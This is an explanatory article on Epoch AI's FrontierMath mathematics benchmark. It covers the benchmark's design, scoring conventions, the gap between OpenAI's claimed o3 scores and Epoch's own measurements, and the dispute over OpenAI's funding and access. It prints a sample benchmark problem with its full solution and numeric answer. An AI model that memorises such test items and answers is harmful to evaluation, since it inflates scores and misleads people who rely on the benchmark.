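# FrontierMath as a target for AI developers, from the o3 announcement to saturation

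## What is FrontierMath, and how does it work?

FrontierMath is a benchmark of several hundred very hard mathematics problems for measuring how well AI systems reason. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with known answers, used to compare AI systems with each other or with earlier ones. Epoch AI, a non-profit that studies the progress of AI, released FrontierMath on November 8, 2024, and keeps all but a few of the problems secret. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, paid for the benchmark's creation. AI developers quoted FrontierMath scores when they presented new models, until 2026, when the best systems had solved nearly all of the problems.

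### Why Epoch AI wanted a new test

By the autumn of 2024, the leading AI models got almost everything right on the usual mathematics benchmarks, so the tests could no longer separate them. Researchers call this saturation. The best models scored above 90% on GSM8K, which consists of grade-school word problems, and on MATH, which consists of high-school competition problems. Live Science's *Mathematicians devised novel problems to challenge advanced AIs' reasoning skills* reported a score of 98% on the mathematics questions in MMLU, a broad exam that covers many school and university subjects. Elliot Glazer, the mathematician Epoch had hired that September to work on FrontierMath, wrote with colleagues in the paper introducing it that most existing benchmarks stopped at high-school and college mathematics.

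*FrontierMath*, the announcement that accompanied the paper (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024), gave two reasons for choosing mathematics. First, a long mathematical argument is a demanding test of reasoning, because each step builds exactly on the one before and a single mistake ruins the result. Second, a computer can often check the answer, so nobody has to pay experts to grade answers or argue about whether they are good enough.

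### The design

More than 60 mathematicians wrote the problems, including professors, Fields medalists and people who set questions for the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the leading contest for high-school students. Epoch asked that every problem be new and unpublished, so that it could not have appeared in a model's training data. The answer had to be a whole number, a matrix, or an algebraic expression in SymPy, a Python library for symbolic mathematics, so that a program could check it. It also had to be "guessproof", which Epoch defined as less than a 1% chance of guessing the right answer without doing the mathematics. Other mathematicians then reviewed each problem for correctness, ambiguity and difficulty, and looked for shortcuts around the hard part.

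Epoch reviewed a random sample of problems a second time and found errors in about 1 in 20. That estimate was much too low, and in June 2026 Epoch replaced the whole set with a corrected version.

Evan Chen, a mathematician and olympiad coach who worked with Epoch, compared FrontierMath problems with olympiad problems in remarks reported by eWeek. Both need a creative idea, but an olympiad problem should be elementary and take little work to carry out, while specialist knowledge and heavy computation are welcome in FrontierMath. The solver also has to write and run an algorithm instead of writing the proof a contest would require.

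### A sample problem

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath problems* gives five sample problems with full solutions, one from each fifth of the difficulty range. "Orbit counting of matrix tuples", rated Medium-Low, is the easiest to follow.

It concerns lists of four matrices, A₁, A₂, A₃ and A₄. Each is an invertible 1000-by-1000 grid of complex numbers, and the four must satisfy these conditions:

- Each matrix is its own inverse: AᵢAᵢ = I, where I is the identity matrix, which changes nothing.
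- If 3j − i is a positive multiple of 5, then AᵢAⱼAᵢ⁻¹Aⱼ⁻¹ = AⱼAᵢ.
- Every other pair commutes, so that AᵢAⱼ = AⱼAᵢ. (The published solution treats pairs without regard to order.)

Two lists count as the same if a change of coordinates turns one into the other, meaning that a single invertible matrix B satisfies A′ᵢ = BAᵢB⁻¹ for all four pairs of corresponding matrices Aᵢ and A′ᵢ. The task is to count the different lists.

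There are infinitely many such matrices, so a computer cannot check them all, and the solver has to recognize what the conditions describe. Trying the numbers 1 to 4 in the rule about multiples of 5 gives three special pairs: (1, 2), (2, 4) and (4, 3). The rule gives 0 for i = 3 and j = 1, which is a multiple of 5 but not a positive one, and including that pair would change the problem. Because each matrix is its own inverse, the condition on the special pairs simplifies to (AᵢAⱼ)³ = I.

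Taken in the order A₁, A₂, A₄, A₃, the matrices obey exactly the same rules as the four ways to swap two neighbors in a row of five objects. Doing a swap twice restores the row. Swaps that do not overlap can be done in either order. Doing two overlapping swaps one after the other, and repeating the pair until it has been done three times, also restores the row. So the four matrices are a copy, in 1000 dimensions, of the 120 ways to rearrange five objects. Mathematicians call those rearrangements the symmetric group S₅, and they call a copy of a group in matrices a representation.

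A standard theorem finishes the conceptual work. Every representation of S₅ breaks up into indivisible blocks, and there are only seven kinds of block, with sizes 1, 1, 4, 4, 5, 5 and 6. Up to a change of coordinates, all that matters is how many blocks of each kind there are. The original question has become one about coins: in how many ways can someone pay 1000 with coins worth 1, 4, 5 and 6, if the first three values each come in two colors? The answer is the coefficient of t¹⁰⁰⁰ in the power series

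1 / [(1 − t)² (1 − t⁴)² (1 − t⁵)² (1 − t⁶)],

and a few lines of code give it as 625,243,878,951.

Nothing in the wording of the problem hints at that twelve-digit answer, and knowing its rough size would not help. Someone who forgot that blocks of size 4 come in two kinds would get a different number and no credit. The solver can use code for the final count, but code is of little use before the solver has spotted S₅.

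The model submits its answer as a short Python function named answer(), which returns the number. Epoch's software runs the function for at most 30 seconds and compares the result with the stored solution. According to Our World in Data's *Share of FrontierMath problems solved correctly by AI models* (2026), a correct answer scores one point and anything else scores zero.

The grading checks only the final answer, so a model can get credit without fully justifying it, and how easily it can do so varies by problem. Another of the samples asks for the smallest prime number with a certain property, and the answer is 9811. The published solution finds 9811 by factoring two large numbers, then gives a separate argument that other primes fail. A model that skipped the second argument would still get credit. In a comment on *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results*, an early 2025 essay on the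 forum LessWrong, a mathematician who contributed problems wrote that the problems "vary greatly in guessability" because not every author took the requirement equally seriously. The 1% figure is better read as a design rule than as a measured property of each problem.

### The four tiers

Epoch AI sorts the problems into tiers. Tier 1 is roughly at the level of a strong undergraduate or an olympiad contestant, Tier 2 a graduate student, and Tier 3 early research. These labels are loose. Epoch's *How well do humans perform on FrontierMath?* calls Tier 3 research level, while its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* describes the hardest Tier 3 problems as suitable for an advanced graduate student and reserves "research-level" for Tier 4.

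The mix of tiers also changed early on. The late November 2024 set had 180 problems, with 25% in Tier 1, 50% in Tier 2 and 25% in Tier 3. By the end of February 2025, Epoch had 300 problems, with 20% in Tier 1, 40% in Tier 2 and 40% in Tier 3. Scores on the later set therefore come from a somewhat harder test, though both sets are called FrontierMath.

Tier 4, dated July 1, 2025, consists of 50 problems in fields from number theory to topology. According to Scientific American, Glazer had found by April that o4-mini, a small reasoning model from OpenAI, could solve around 20% of the existing questions, and he moved on to a harder tier. Epoch AI invited several dozen mathematicians to a two-day symposium to finish the new problems, and asked each to bring one that tested a technique from their own research. Experts may need weeks to solve one problem, and participants told Research in Poland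 (2025) that no mathematician could solve them all.

Epoch also said in its description of Tier 4 that AI might fail to solve some of the problems "for decades". The first scores seemed consistent with this. Wolf (2025) reported in *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics* that o4-mini led with 6.3%, or three problems. Ten months after Epoch finished the tier, an AI research assistant for mathematicians, presented in *AI co-mathematician* (2026), solved 23 of the 48 secret problems. A few of the fifty problems could still have remained unsolved for decades, but the tier as a whole clearly would not.

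The full set thus came to 350 problems. Epoch has published twelve of them, ten from Tiers 1–3 and two from Tier 4. Unless Epoch states otherwise, its scores come from the other 338 (290 in Tiers 1–3 and 48 in Tier 4). The corrected version 2 coincidentally also has 338 problems, but that total includes the public ones. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists 295 in Tiers 1–3 and 43 in Tier 4.

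### The first results, and what mathematicians expected

For the launch, Epoch tested six leading models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-preview, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro. Epoch gave them ample time to think and let them write and run Python code, then try again after seeing the results. None solved more than 2% of the problems. The models had done very well on older tests, so a general weakness at mathematics questions could not explain the low scores.

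Terence Tao, who won the Fields Medal in 2006, looked at the problems and called the research-level ones "extremely challenging". He thought that in the near term, without a real expert in the area, the only way to solve them was to combine a semi-expert, such as a graduate student, with a modern AI and a lot of algebra software. Timothy Gowers, another Fields medalist, said that the problems he saw were outside his area, that he had no idea how to solve them, and that they seemed to be at a different level of difficulty from IMO problems.

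Epoch AI also asked Tao, Gowers, Chen and a third Fields medalist, Richard Borcherds, when AI might do mathematical research by itself. All four thought it possible in principle. Borcherds guessed that AI would overtake humans in about ten years, but stressed how unsure he was. Tao thought it very unlikely that AI would do unassisted research within three or four years. One of his reasons was that models were bad at learning from failed attempts. Another was a lack of data, because in many research areas only a dozen or so papers contain the relevant ideas, and mathematicians publish their best proofs and leave out the false starts.

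By 2026 models were solving many of the benchmark's problems without a semi-expert's help. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* (2026) reports that the strongest version of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 50% on Tiers 1–3. AI was also contributing to research. Epoch AI's *AI in math* reports that 6% of the mathematics preprints it counted from August 2026 credited AI with a substantial research contribution.

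### How to read a score

A FrontierMath percentage means little unless you know how many tries the model had, what tools it used and how long it could think. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025) gives the clearest example, reporting 32 complete runs of OpenAI's GPT-5 on Tiers 1–3.

The single-run score, or pass@1, is the share of problems that a model gets right when it answers each one once. GPT-5 solved 85 of 290, or 29%. Pass@1 is the relevant score for someone who wants to use the model on this kind of problem.

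Pass@N is the share of problems a model solves at least once in N attempts. GPT-5 solved 134 different problems over 32 runs, so its pass@32 was 46%. This figure is meaningful only because lucky guesses are so rare; on a multiple-choice test, enough attempts would bring any model close to 100%. The same distinction applies to people. When Epoch had eight teams of strong students and specialists try 23 of the problems, the average team solved 19%, but the teams together solved about 35%, counting every problem that at least one team solved.

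The gap between the two scores comes from problems that a model solves only some of the time. If it has a one-in-ten chance on each try, and the tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in 32 is 1 − 0.9³², or about 97%. The first few extra attempts therefore solve many of these problems, and later attempts add fewer. Going from one run to two raised GPT-5's total by 5.4 percentage points, but going from 16 to 32 raised it by only 1.5. Epoch then picked ten problems that GPT-5 had never solved and ran it on each another hundred times, and it solved none of them. The model might still be able to solve them with more attempts. Epoch gives the example of a problem with ten steps, each of which the model gets right half the time. The model would need about 709 attempts for an even chance of solving it at least once.

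The scaffold is the software around the model. It provides instructions and tools, and it may retry problems or choose among several answers. In Epoch's standard scaffold, the model can run Python with common mathematics libraries, but each piece of code must finish within 30 seconds. Other scaffolds have offered more. ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI system that could search the web, solved 14 problems that no other system in Epoch's records had solved by October 2025. Epoch considers web search fair because the problems are not online and mathematicians look things up too. *AI co-mathematician* used its own tools and could call the underlying model any number of times, so its 48% on Tier 4 is a score for the whole system and is hard to compare with the score of a model alone.

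Changing the scaffold sometimes changes which problems a model solves but not how many. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5 Pro solved six problems through the ordinary web app and six through Epoch's scaffold. The two runs solved eight different problems between them, for a pass@2 of 17%, compared with 13% for a single run.

Test-time compute is the computation a model uses while answering, as opposed to during training. Epoch limits it by capping the number of tokens, the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes. GPT-5 scored 25% with a budget of 100,000 tokens per problem and 29% with a budget of a million. It had run out of tokens on only 3% of the problems with the smaller budget, so the larger one can't explain all of the four-point gain, and at least one point was probably chance. But newer models reached the limit more often, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath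 Tier 4 (v1, old)* records that Epoch raised the budget tenfold for all models in November 2025.

Contamination is the presence of test problems or their answers in a model's training data. The solution to the matrix problem above is on the open web, so a newer model may reproduce the answer, 625,243,878,951, without solving the problem. Epoch's headline scores leave out the twelve public problems, so memorized answers to them can't raise those scores.

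### Four ways to optimize toward a benchmark

Contamination is only one of the things people have in mind when they suspect a developer of optimizing toward a benchmark. At least four different practices go by that name:

1. Training on the benchmark's problems. The problems or their solutions enter the training data, by accident or on purpose. The model's score then reflects memory as well as skill.
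2. Training on material made to resemble the problems. A developer could pay mathematicians to write new questions in the FrontierMath style, with specialist content and a single checkable answer, and train a model on those. The model never meets a test problem. It becomes better at this sort of question, and may or may not become better at other mathematics, such as writing proofs.
3. Using the scores to choose among models. A developer tries several designs, training runs or versions, tests each one on the benchmark, and keeps whichever does best. No problem enters the training data, yet the benchmark shapes the product.
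4. Setting research priorities by the benchmark. Managers see a prominent test on which every system scores 2%, and put staff and computing power into mathematical reasoning in order to do better.

Much of the early suspicion about FrontierMath was about developers using its scores to steer their work. *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results* says that a benchmark for a general ability like mathematics probably speeds up AI progress, "by providing a metric to iterate against". The contributor who commented on guessability thought OpenAI was likely "hill-climbing" on FrontierMath (making one change after another and keeping those that raise the score), at least indirectly. Both remarks were informed guesses, made without evidence from inside an AI lab.

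Each practice requires different evidence. If a developer trained on the test's problems, its model should do better on those than on comparable problems the developer has never had. This comparison can't detect training on similar problems, because the withheld problems resemble the training material just as much as the others. Choosing the highest-scoring of several models inflates the score slightly, because the top score partly reflects luck. Tier 4 has 48 problems, each worth about two percentage points, so two lucky answers make one version look four points better than an equally able one. A shift in research priorities need not distort the score, because the model really is better at mathematics. Evidence for why it improved would have to come from the laboratory's budgets, hiring and plans.

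## What did OpenAI claim for o3, and did the score hold up?

In December 2024, OpenAI announced that its new model, o3, had solved more than 25% of FrontierMath, when no other model had passed 2%. OpenAI released o3 to the public four months later, and Epoch AI measured its score at about 10%. The higher score came from an earlier version of the model, which OpenAI had run with settings it did not describe.

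### The announcement

OpenAI presented o3 and a smaller, cheaper model, o3-mini, on December 20, 2024, in the last of twelve daily livestreams. Both were reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and followed o1, which OpenAI had launched that autumn. OpenAI did not release either model that day, but it invited safety researchers to apply for early access.

Mark Chen, who led research at OpenAI, presented o3's scores. According to the transcript in Coconote's *AI Frontier Models and Safety Testing*, o3 got 96.7% on AIME, an American high-school competition in which every answer is a whole number, and 87.7% on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions. Chen said that such scores were close to saturation and that the field needed harder tests. He called FrontierMath the toughest mathematical benchmark in existence and said that every model on the market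 scored below 2% on it, while o3 "in aggressive test time settings" scored over 25%.

Chen did not say what those settings were, so viewers did not learn how long o3 thought about each problem, what tools it had, or how many answers it drafted before submitting one. The chart showed two bars for o3, a short dark one and a light one that rose to 25.2%, and nobody on the livestream explained the difference. People who measured the dark bar put it at 7% or 8%. Second Thoughts' *LLMs Fight With Both Hands Tied Behind Their Back* guessed that the two bars stood for low-compute and high-compute modes.

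OpenAI was much more open about the next benchmark on the livestream, ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles in which the solver has to infer a rule from a few examples. Greg Kamradt, the president of the foundation that runs the test, said on the stream that his team had verified two scores, 75.7% with limited computing power and 87.5% with far more. No outsider confirmed the FrontierMath score in this way, and Epoch AI took no part in OpenAI's FrontierMath runs for o3 or o3-mini.

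Chen's comparison of 25% with 2% therefore set o3's score under generous settings against older models' scores under ordinary ones. The dark bar was probably the fairer comparison. By that measure, o3 had roughly quadrupled the previous best score, which was a very large improvement on a six-week-old test but much smaller than the twelvefold jump reported in the news.

### How people received it

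The blogger thezvi, in *o3, Oh My*, collected reactions from OpenAI and Epoch staff. Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, said that FrontierMath was the result that excited him most, and that saturating such tests would suggest AI was passing the best humans in certain domains. His colleague Nat McAleese used the score to answer a worry about contamination. With results this strong, he wrote, people might fear that test problems had slipped into the training data, but FrontierMath and ARC-AGI came with strong guarantees against that. (OpenAI itself had access to most of the FrontierMath problems and solutions, as Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* later disclosed.)

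Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, wrote that he was impressed. His median forecast for the end of 2025 had been 25%, with an 80% chance of a score between 14% and 60%, so the result came about a year early. He described the 25.2% as pass@1, the single-run score, and noted that o1-preview had scored about 2% on that measure and about 6% with eight attempts per problem.

A "pass@1" score counts one submitted answer per problem. This rules out the crudest way of inflating a score, in which the model submits many answers and gets credit if any of them is right. But a system can still draft hundreds of answers in private, pick one, and submit only that.

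Besiroglu and Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, announced the next day that they would build Tier 4. Glazer also explained that a quarter of FrontierMath's problems were at the level of a strong undergraduate or an olympiad contestant. Many people had assumed from remarks by Terence Tao and Timothy Gowers that all of them were research mathematics. In principle, a model could have scored 25% by solving only the easier problems. Glazer said that o3 had in fact solved problems in all three tiers, though it probably still struggled with the hardest ones in Tier 3.

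Reactions changed in January 2025, when OpenAI's funding of the benchmark became widely known. Meyer (2025), in *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’*, reported that Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of claims about AI, thought OpenAI had structured the presentation to make itself look closer to human-level AI than it was. Glazer, quoted in The Decoder, was less critical. He believed OpenAI had reported its score accurately, but said Epoch could not vouch for it until it had tested the model itself on problems whose solutions OpenAI had not seen.

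### Three scores for o3-mini

OpenAI released o3-mini on January 31, 2025, so outsiders could now test at least the smaller model. OpenAI (2025) wrote in its release post that o3-mini, with high reasoning effort and a Python tool, solved over 32% of FrontierMath problems on the first attempt, including more than 28% of the Tier 3 problems. It called these numbers provisional. The chart in the same post showed that without tools, the model solved about 9% of the problems on one attempt and 20% when given eight attempts per problem.

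Epoch ran the same model at the same setting and got 11%. Its scaffold includes Python, so the natural comparison is with OpenAI's 32% with tools, but the result was close to the 9% OpenAI reported without tools. Something other than Python access must therefore account for most of the difference between OpenAI's two scores, and the post does not say what.

A mathematician who had written problems for FrontierMath found it exhausting that the simple question of how well a model does on the benchmark had two answers that differed by a factor of three. He made this complaint in a comment on *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, a LessWrong essay from early 2025.

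### Epoch's test of the released o3

OpenAI released the full o3 and o4-mini in mid-April 2025, and Epoch published its results on April 18. Crouse (2025), in *OpenAI's o3*, reported that o3 scored about 10% and o4-mini between 15% and 19%. Even o3-mini scored slightly higher than o3, but that ranking means little because, with 290 problems, chance alone moves a score of 10% by about two points in either direction.

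Epoch had used its standard scaffold on the 290 secret problems of Tiers 1–3, with a budget of 100,000 tokens for each.

ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) reports OpenAI's account of the difference. When the foundation was retesting o3 on its own puzzles, OpenAI confirmed that the released o3 was a different model from the one it presented in December. OpenAI had tuned the new version for chat and other products and added the ability to work with images. It also said that the December version had used an amount of test-time compute that the released o3 does not offer. These statements were about o3 in general, but they apply to FrontierMath too.

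| Model | Who ran it | Conditions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3, December 2024 version | OpenAI | Dark bar, unexplained | about 7–8% |
| o3, December 2024 version | OpenAI | Light bar, "aggressive" settings | 25.2% |
| o3-mini (high) | OpenAI | No tools, one attempt | about 9% |
| o3-mini (high) | OpenAI | No tools, eight attempts | 20% |
| o3-mini (high) | OpenAI | Python, first attempt, other settings unexplained | over 32% |
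| o3-mini (high) | Epoch AI | Python, one attempt | 11% |
| o3, released version | Epoch AI | Python, one attempt | about 10% |
| o4-mini | Epoch AI | Python, one attempt | 15–19% |

The released o3 scored about as high as the dark bar had indicated in December, so that bar was a better guide than the light one to the performance customers would get.

### What explains the gap?

Epoch AI said its results might differ from OpenAI's because OpenAI used a stronger scaffold, more test-time compute, or a different set of problems. The change of model is another possible reason.

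The effect of the problem set is the easiest to check, because we can calculate an upper limit for it. OpenAI tested o3 on the November 2024 set of 180 problems, and Epoch used the 290 secret problems of the February 2025 set. In the later set, Tier 3 makes up 40% of the problems instead of 25%, and the shares of Tiers 1 and 2 are each a fifth smaller. If o3 had solved no Tier 3 problems, its score would also have fallen by a fifth, from 25% to 20%. It did solve some, so the real effect should be smaller.

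With a score of 32% overall and a published score of 28% on Tier 3, o3-mini must have solved about 33% of the other problems. In the newer mix, where Tier 3 makes up 40% of the problems, it would score 0.6 × 33 + 0.4 × 28, or about 31%. The change of mix therefore explains about one point of the 21-point gap.

Both estimates assume that the new problems were no harder than the old ones in the same tier. But a gap would remain even if all 180 old problems had stayed in the benchmark and o3 had failed every new one. It had solved about 45 of the old problems, and 45 out of 290 is 16%. If the ten problems that Epoch removed from the secret set and published had all been among those 45, the score would still be 12%. The different set of problems probably accounts for a few points at most.

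The best evidence of how much the change of model mattered comes from ARC-AGI, because ARC Prize itself tested both versions of o3. The December version scored 76% with limited compute and 88% with much more. The released version scored 41% on low reasoning effort and 53% on medium. On high effort it often failed to return an answer, so ARC Prize left those runs out of its rankings. The score fell, as it did on FrontierMath, and a different tester can't explain this fall. But OpenAI had trained the December version on part of the ARC-AGI data and had not directly trained the released version on it, so the comparison can't separate the loss of that training from the loss of compute or the tuning for products.

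The o3-mini results suggest that a change of model was not the main cause of the gap. OpenAI published the 32% score on the day it released o3-mini, yet Epoch measured 11%. A change of model could explain that only if OpenAI had tested an internal version it never released. The contributor who complained about the threefold difference came to think this was largely what had happened, but OpenAI's post doesn't mention such a version.

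That leaves compute and scaffold. GPT-5 later gained little from a tenfold token budget, but this is weak evidence against compute because it had rarely used up the smaller budget. Actually using ten times as many tokens could have a larger effect, and OpenAI seems to have got o3-mini to do that. Glazer, who had read the records of o3-mini's reasoning in the high-scoring run, wrote in a comment on *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results* that they were extremely long. He described the model going back and forth over its reasoning, correcting many of its own errors, and backtracking until it reached an approach it expressed confidence in.

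OpenAI's o3-mini release post also gives direct evidence that the company's scaffolds could add this many points. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing faults in real software, o3-mini solved 39% of the tasks with an open-source scaffold and 61% with OpenAI's internal tools. That difference of 22 percentage points is almost the same as the 21-point gap on FrontierMath. The match is partly a coincidence, because good tools help more with coding tasks than with mathematics problems, but the result still makes the FrontierMath gap much easier to explain.

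The effects of compute and scaffold are hard to separate because the scaffold often determines how a model uses compute. For example, it may prompt the model to check its work, or run it many times and combine the answers. Together, compute and scaffold are the most likely explanation for most of the gap.

### How voting can raise a score

One common way to use more compute is a majority vote, in which the scaffold runs the model many times on the same problem and submits the most common answer.

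Suppose a model takes a test of 100 problems. It solves each of 10 problems in 70% of runs, solves each of another 20 in 20% of runs, and never solves the other 70. On average, it solves 10 × 0.7 + 20 × 0.2 = 11 problems per run, for a single-run score of 11%.

If the model runs 64 times on each problem and the most common answer is submitted, the right answer wins easily on the first ten problems. On each of the next twenty, the right answer turns up in only about 13 of the 64 runs. But wrong answers can differ from one another, and if all 51 do, each gets one vote and the right answer wins with 13. The score rises to almost 30%, although the model has not improved. A vote over just six runs would bring it to about 18%, if ties are broken at random.

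The result depends on the wrong answers being scattered. Suppose instead that each of the twenty harder problems contains a trap that leads the model to the same wrong answer in 30% of runs. With enough runs, that wrong answer outnumbers the right one on all twenty. The model then gets only the ten easier problems right and scores 10%, slightly worse than a single run.

This method works well on FrontierMath because the answers are typically large whole numbers or complicated expressions, so two unrelated mistakes seldom produce the same one. Wrong answers match much more often on a multiple-choice test, where there are only a few options. Voting also differs from pass@N. In the example, pass@64 would also be almost 30%, but someone who knows the solution has to pick out the correct attempt. Voting doesn't require knowing the solution, so a developer can fairly describe the result as a first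 attempt.

OpenAI may have used majority voting to get o3's 25%. It used the technique elsewhere. The shaded parts of the AIME bars in the o3-mini release post show a vote over 64 answers, and in the most expensive ARC-AGI runs OpenAI had o3 produce 1,024 samples for each puzzle. But the long records that Glazer read show a model correcting itself within a single line of reasoning, which can raise a score without a vote. Glazer did not know what the higher scores meant. He listed extreme compute, tools, scaffolding and majority voting as possibilities, perhaps in combination.

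He was confident about one practical point, that the public could not get that level of performance out of the model. The 25% probably really measured what OpenAI could do in its own laboratory at high cost, but it was a poor guide to the product. OpenAI did become more careful about one such comparison. *Introducing o3 and o4-mini* warned readers not to compare AIME scores that the models achieved with tools to the scores of models without them.

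Publicly available models reached o3's claimed score within the year. Epoch AI reported that by October 2025, GPT-5 had scored 25% in Epoch's standard setup on the newer and harder set, and ChatGPT Agent had scored 27% in a single run. Besiroglu had expected 25% at the end of 2025, so publicly available models beat his forecast by a few months, rather than by the year that o3's claimed score had suggested.

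### Why a model with 32% could not solve olympiad problems

The o3 score also misled people about what kind of mathematics the models could do. David Matolcsi, a former olympiad silver medalist from Hungary, wrote in *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results* that the 25% had frightened him. When he asked Glazer about it the next day, Glazer was shocked too, and expected o3 to "crush the IMO" and win an easy gold medal.

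When o3-mini came out with an even higher FrontierMath score, Matolcsi tried it on competition problems. To the best of his knowledge, it could not solve any problems from recent International Mathematical Olympiads. He then tested it on KöMaL, a monthly Hungarian competition for high-school students. The model solved around 40% of the five-point problems and very few of the six-point ones, which are the hardest. He judged it to be about as good as the best eighth-grader in Hungary, and somewhat worse than he had been in ninth grade.

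One of the problems it failed concerns a grasshopper that jumps around on the positive whole numbers and visits each of them exactly once. The task is to decide whether the lengths of its jumps can also include every positive whole number exactly once. They can, and the proof is short. At any stage, the grasshopper has visited only finitely many numbers and used only finitely many lengths. To use the smallest missing length, it jumps so far away that all the numbers nearby are unvisited, then makes a jump of that length. To visit the smallest missing number, it first jumps even farther out, then returns to that number in a single jump longer than any before it. Repeating these two steps forever covers every number and every length. The problem requires no advanced knowledge or calculation, and four ninth-graders and one eighth-grader solved it in the competition. Matolcsi tried o3-mini on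 it many times, and the model got even the yes-or-no answer wrong every time.

Matolcsi's main explanation was the format. FrontierMath accepts only answers that a program can check, while olympiads require proofs. He had helped choose problems for contests with numerical answers, and had found it surprisingly hard to come up with creative ones. He wrote that the main idea of an AIME problem is almost always obvious to someone who has seen enough similar problems, and that the difficulty is in calculating correctly under time pressure. He suspected that many FrontierMath problems had turned out the same way despite their writers' efforts.

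The Tier 3 score seemed to him to support this. If o3-mini solved 28% of the research-level problems and 32% of the whole set, then the tiers, which reflect difficulty for people, were a poor guide to difficulty for the model. He guessed that a similar share of problems at each level had turned out to need no real ideas. Second Thoughts supports this guess with a detail from Glazer, that Epoch rates how much background a problem requires separately from how much creativity it takes. A problem can be very hard for most mathematicians because few of them know the field, but a language model that has absorbed the field's literature gets past that obstacle easily.

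But the evidence from the tiers is weaker than it looks, because it comes only from OpenAI's own run. When Epoch tested o3-mini at medium effort, the model did much better on Tier 1 than on Tiers 2 and 3, as one would expect if the tiers also track difficulty for AI. Perhaps the extra compute in OpenAI's run helped most on the harder problems. If so, the similar scores across tiers would be a result of long reasoning, not a sign that the hard problems were easier than their tiers suggested.

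Glazer's reply to the essay supported the same conclusion. Matolcsi had used the ordinary chat version of o3-mini, which scored 11% in Epoch's test, not 32%. So the comparison was partly between two different systems, a costly one tested on FrontierMath and a cheap one tested on the olympiad problems. Matolcsi had doubted that more thinking time would help, because the model seemed to go in circles. After Glazer described the long records, in which the model often caught its own mistakes, Matolcsi added a note calling this an interesting update, though he stood by most of his argument. Glazer said he would revise his olympiad predictions based on what he had learned from the records.

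Neither of them could determine how well the high-compute version would have done on proofs, because OpenAI had published no olympiad results for it. Other tests confirmed that the public models were weak at proofs. In March 2025, researchers tested o3-mini and five other leading models on the new USA Mathematical Olympiad problems within hours of the contest, and expert graders gave none of them more than 5%.

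The weakness did not last long. According to Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO*, Google had announced by May 2025 that a version of Gemini had solved a medium-hard problem from that same contest. In July, AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. This fulfilled Glazer's prediction about seven months after he made it, though with newer models than the one that prompted it.

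## Who paid for FrontierMath, and who could see the problems?

OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and owns the 300 problems in Tiers 1–3. It can read all of them and has the solutions to more than 80%. Other AI developers have received only the few problems that Epoch AI has published. Epoch first acknowledged OpenAI's support on the day of the o3 presentation. A month later, after a contractor had complained in public, it explained who owned the problems and who could see them.

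### The pilot and the commission

Nat Friedman, a technology investor and former chief executive of GitHub, paid for a pilot of the benchmark. An adviser on the pilot later wrote that it had concentrated on olympiad-level problems, and that their main recommendation had been to aim for research level. Epoch AI approached several possible funders for the full benchmark and reached an agreement with OpenAI, which provided money and technical expertise and commissioned 300 problems.

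Epoch did not give the price in its account of the deal, but the fees it paid to mathematicians give some idea of the scale. *Some lessons from the OpenAI-FrontierMath debacle*, a LessWrong essay, puts them at around $300 to $1,000 per problem. For 300 problems, that comes to between $90,000 and $300,000, before the cost of Epoch's staff and of reviewing the problems.

### How OpenAI's role became public

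The agreement required Epoch to get OpenAI's permission before naming it publicly. Epoch asked before it launched the benchmark in November 2024, but received permission only in time for the o3 presentation in December. Meanwhile, it published four versions of the FrontierMath paper, none of which mentioned OpenAI.

Epoch posted the fifth version on December 20, about seven hours before the livestream. As The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3* reports, it had a new footnote: "We gratefully acknowledge OpenAI for their support in creating the benchmark." A reader could have taken "support" to mean advice or free use of OpenAI's models. Epoch did not mention in the footnote that OpenAI had commissioned the problems, owned them and held most of the solutions.

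On January 18, 2025, a contractor on the project who used the name "meemi" complained on LessWrong that Epoch had not told the mathematicians about OpenAI's involvement, even after the o3 presentation. The contractor had also heard second-hand that OpenAI had the problems and answers. According to The Decoder, the mathematicians' non-disclosure agreements only required them to keep the problems confidential. Epoch had told them not to discuss the problems by email or write them up in shared online editors, to prevent leaks. The contractor said most of them believed that the problems would stay private and that only Epoch would use them.

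Replying for Epoch in the comments, Tamay Besiroglu confirmed that OpenAI had access to a large fraction of the problems and solutions. He called Epoch's lack of openness a mistake and wrote that Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors. News outlets reported the story within days. Meyer asked OpenAI whether it had used its access when training o3 and had received no answer by January 21, though an OpenAI researcher soon publicly denied that it had.

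Within a week of the LessWrong post, Epoch published a formal clarification that set out the ownership and access terms for the first time. Epoch also promised to tell future contributors about industry funding and data access before they agreed to take part.

### What Epoch was free to tell contributors

Besiroglu's apology and Epoch AI's formal clarification differ on how much the contract restricted what Epoch could disclose. Besiroglu wrote that it "specifically prevented" Epoch from disclosing the source of the funding and OpenAI's access to the data. In the clarification, Epoch wrote that the contract did not stop it from telling contributors that an AI company was sponsoring the work.

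Both statements can be true if the contract barred Epoch from naming OpenAI but not from saying that an AI company was paying. Besiroglu's comment supports this reading. He wrote that Epoch had told some of the mathematicians that it had funding from an AI lab, without naming the lab, but had not done so systematically. The contract therefore explains why Epoch did not name OpenAI to contributors, but not why it never told many of them that an AI company was involved. Epoch accepted the blame for that omission.

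The clarification mentions only sponsorship, so it does not settle whether the contract also barred Epoch from telling contributors that the unnamed sponsor would receive their problems and solutions. That information would have mattered at least as much as the funding to someone deciding whether to take part. Epoch also did not blame the contract for its silence about ownership and access between December 20 and the clarification, when OpenAI had already agreed to be named.

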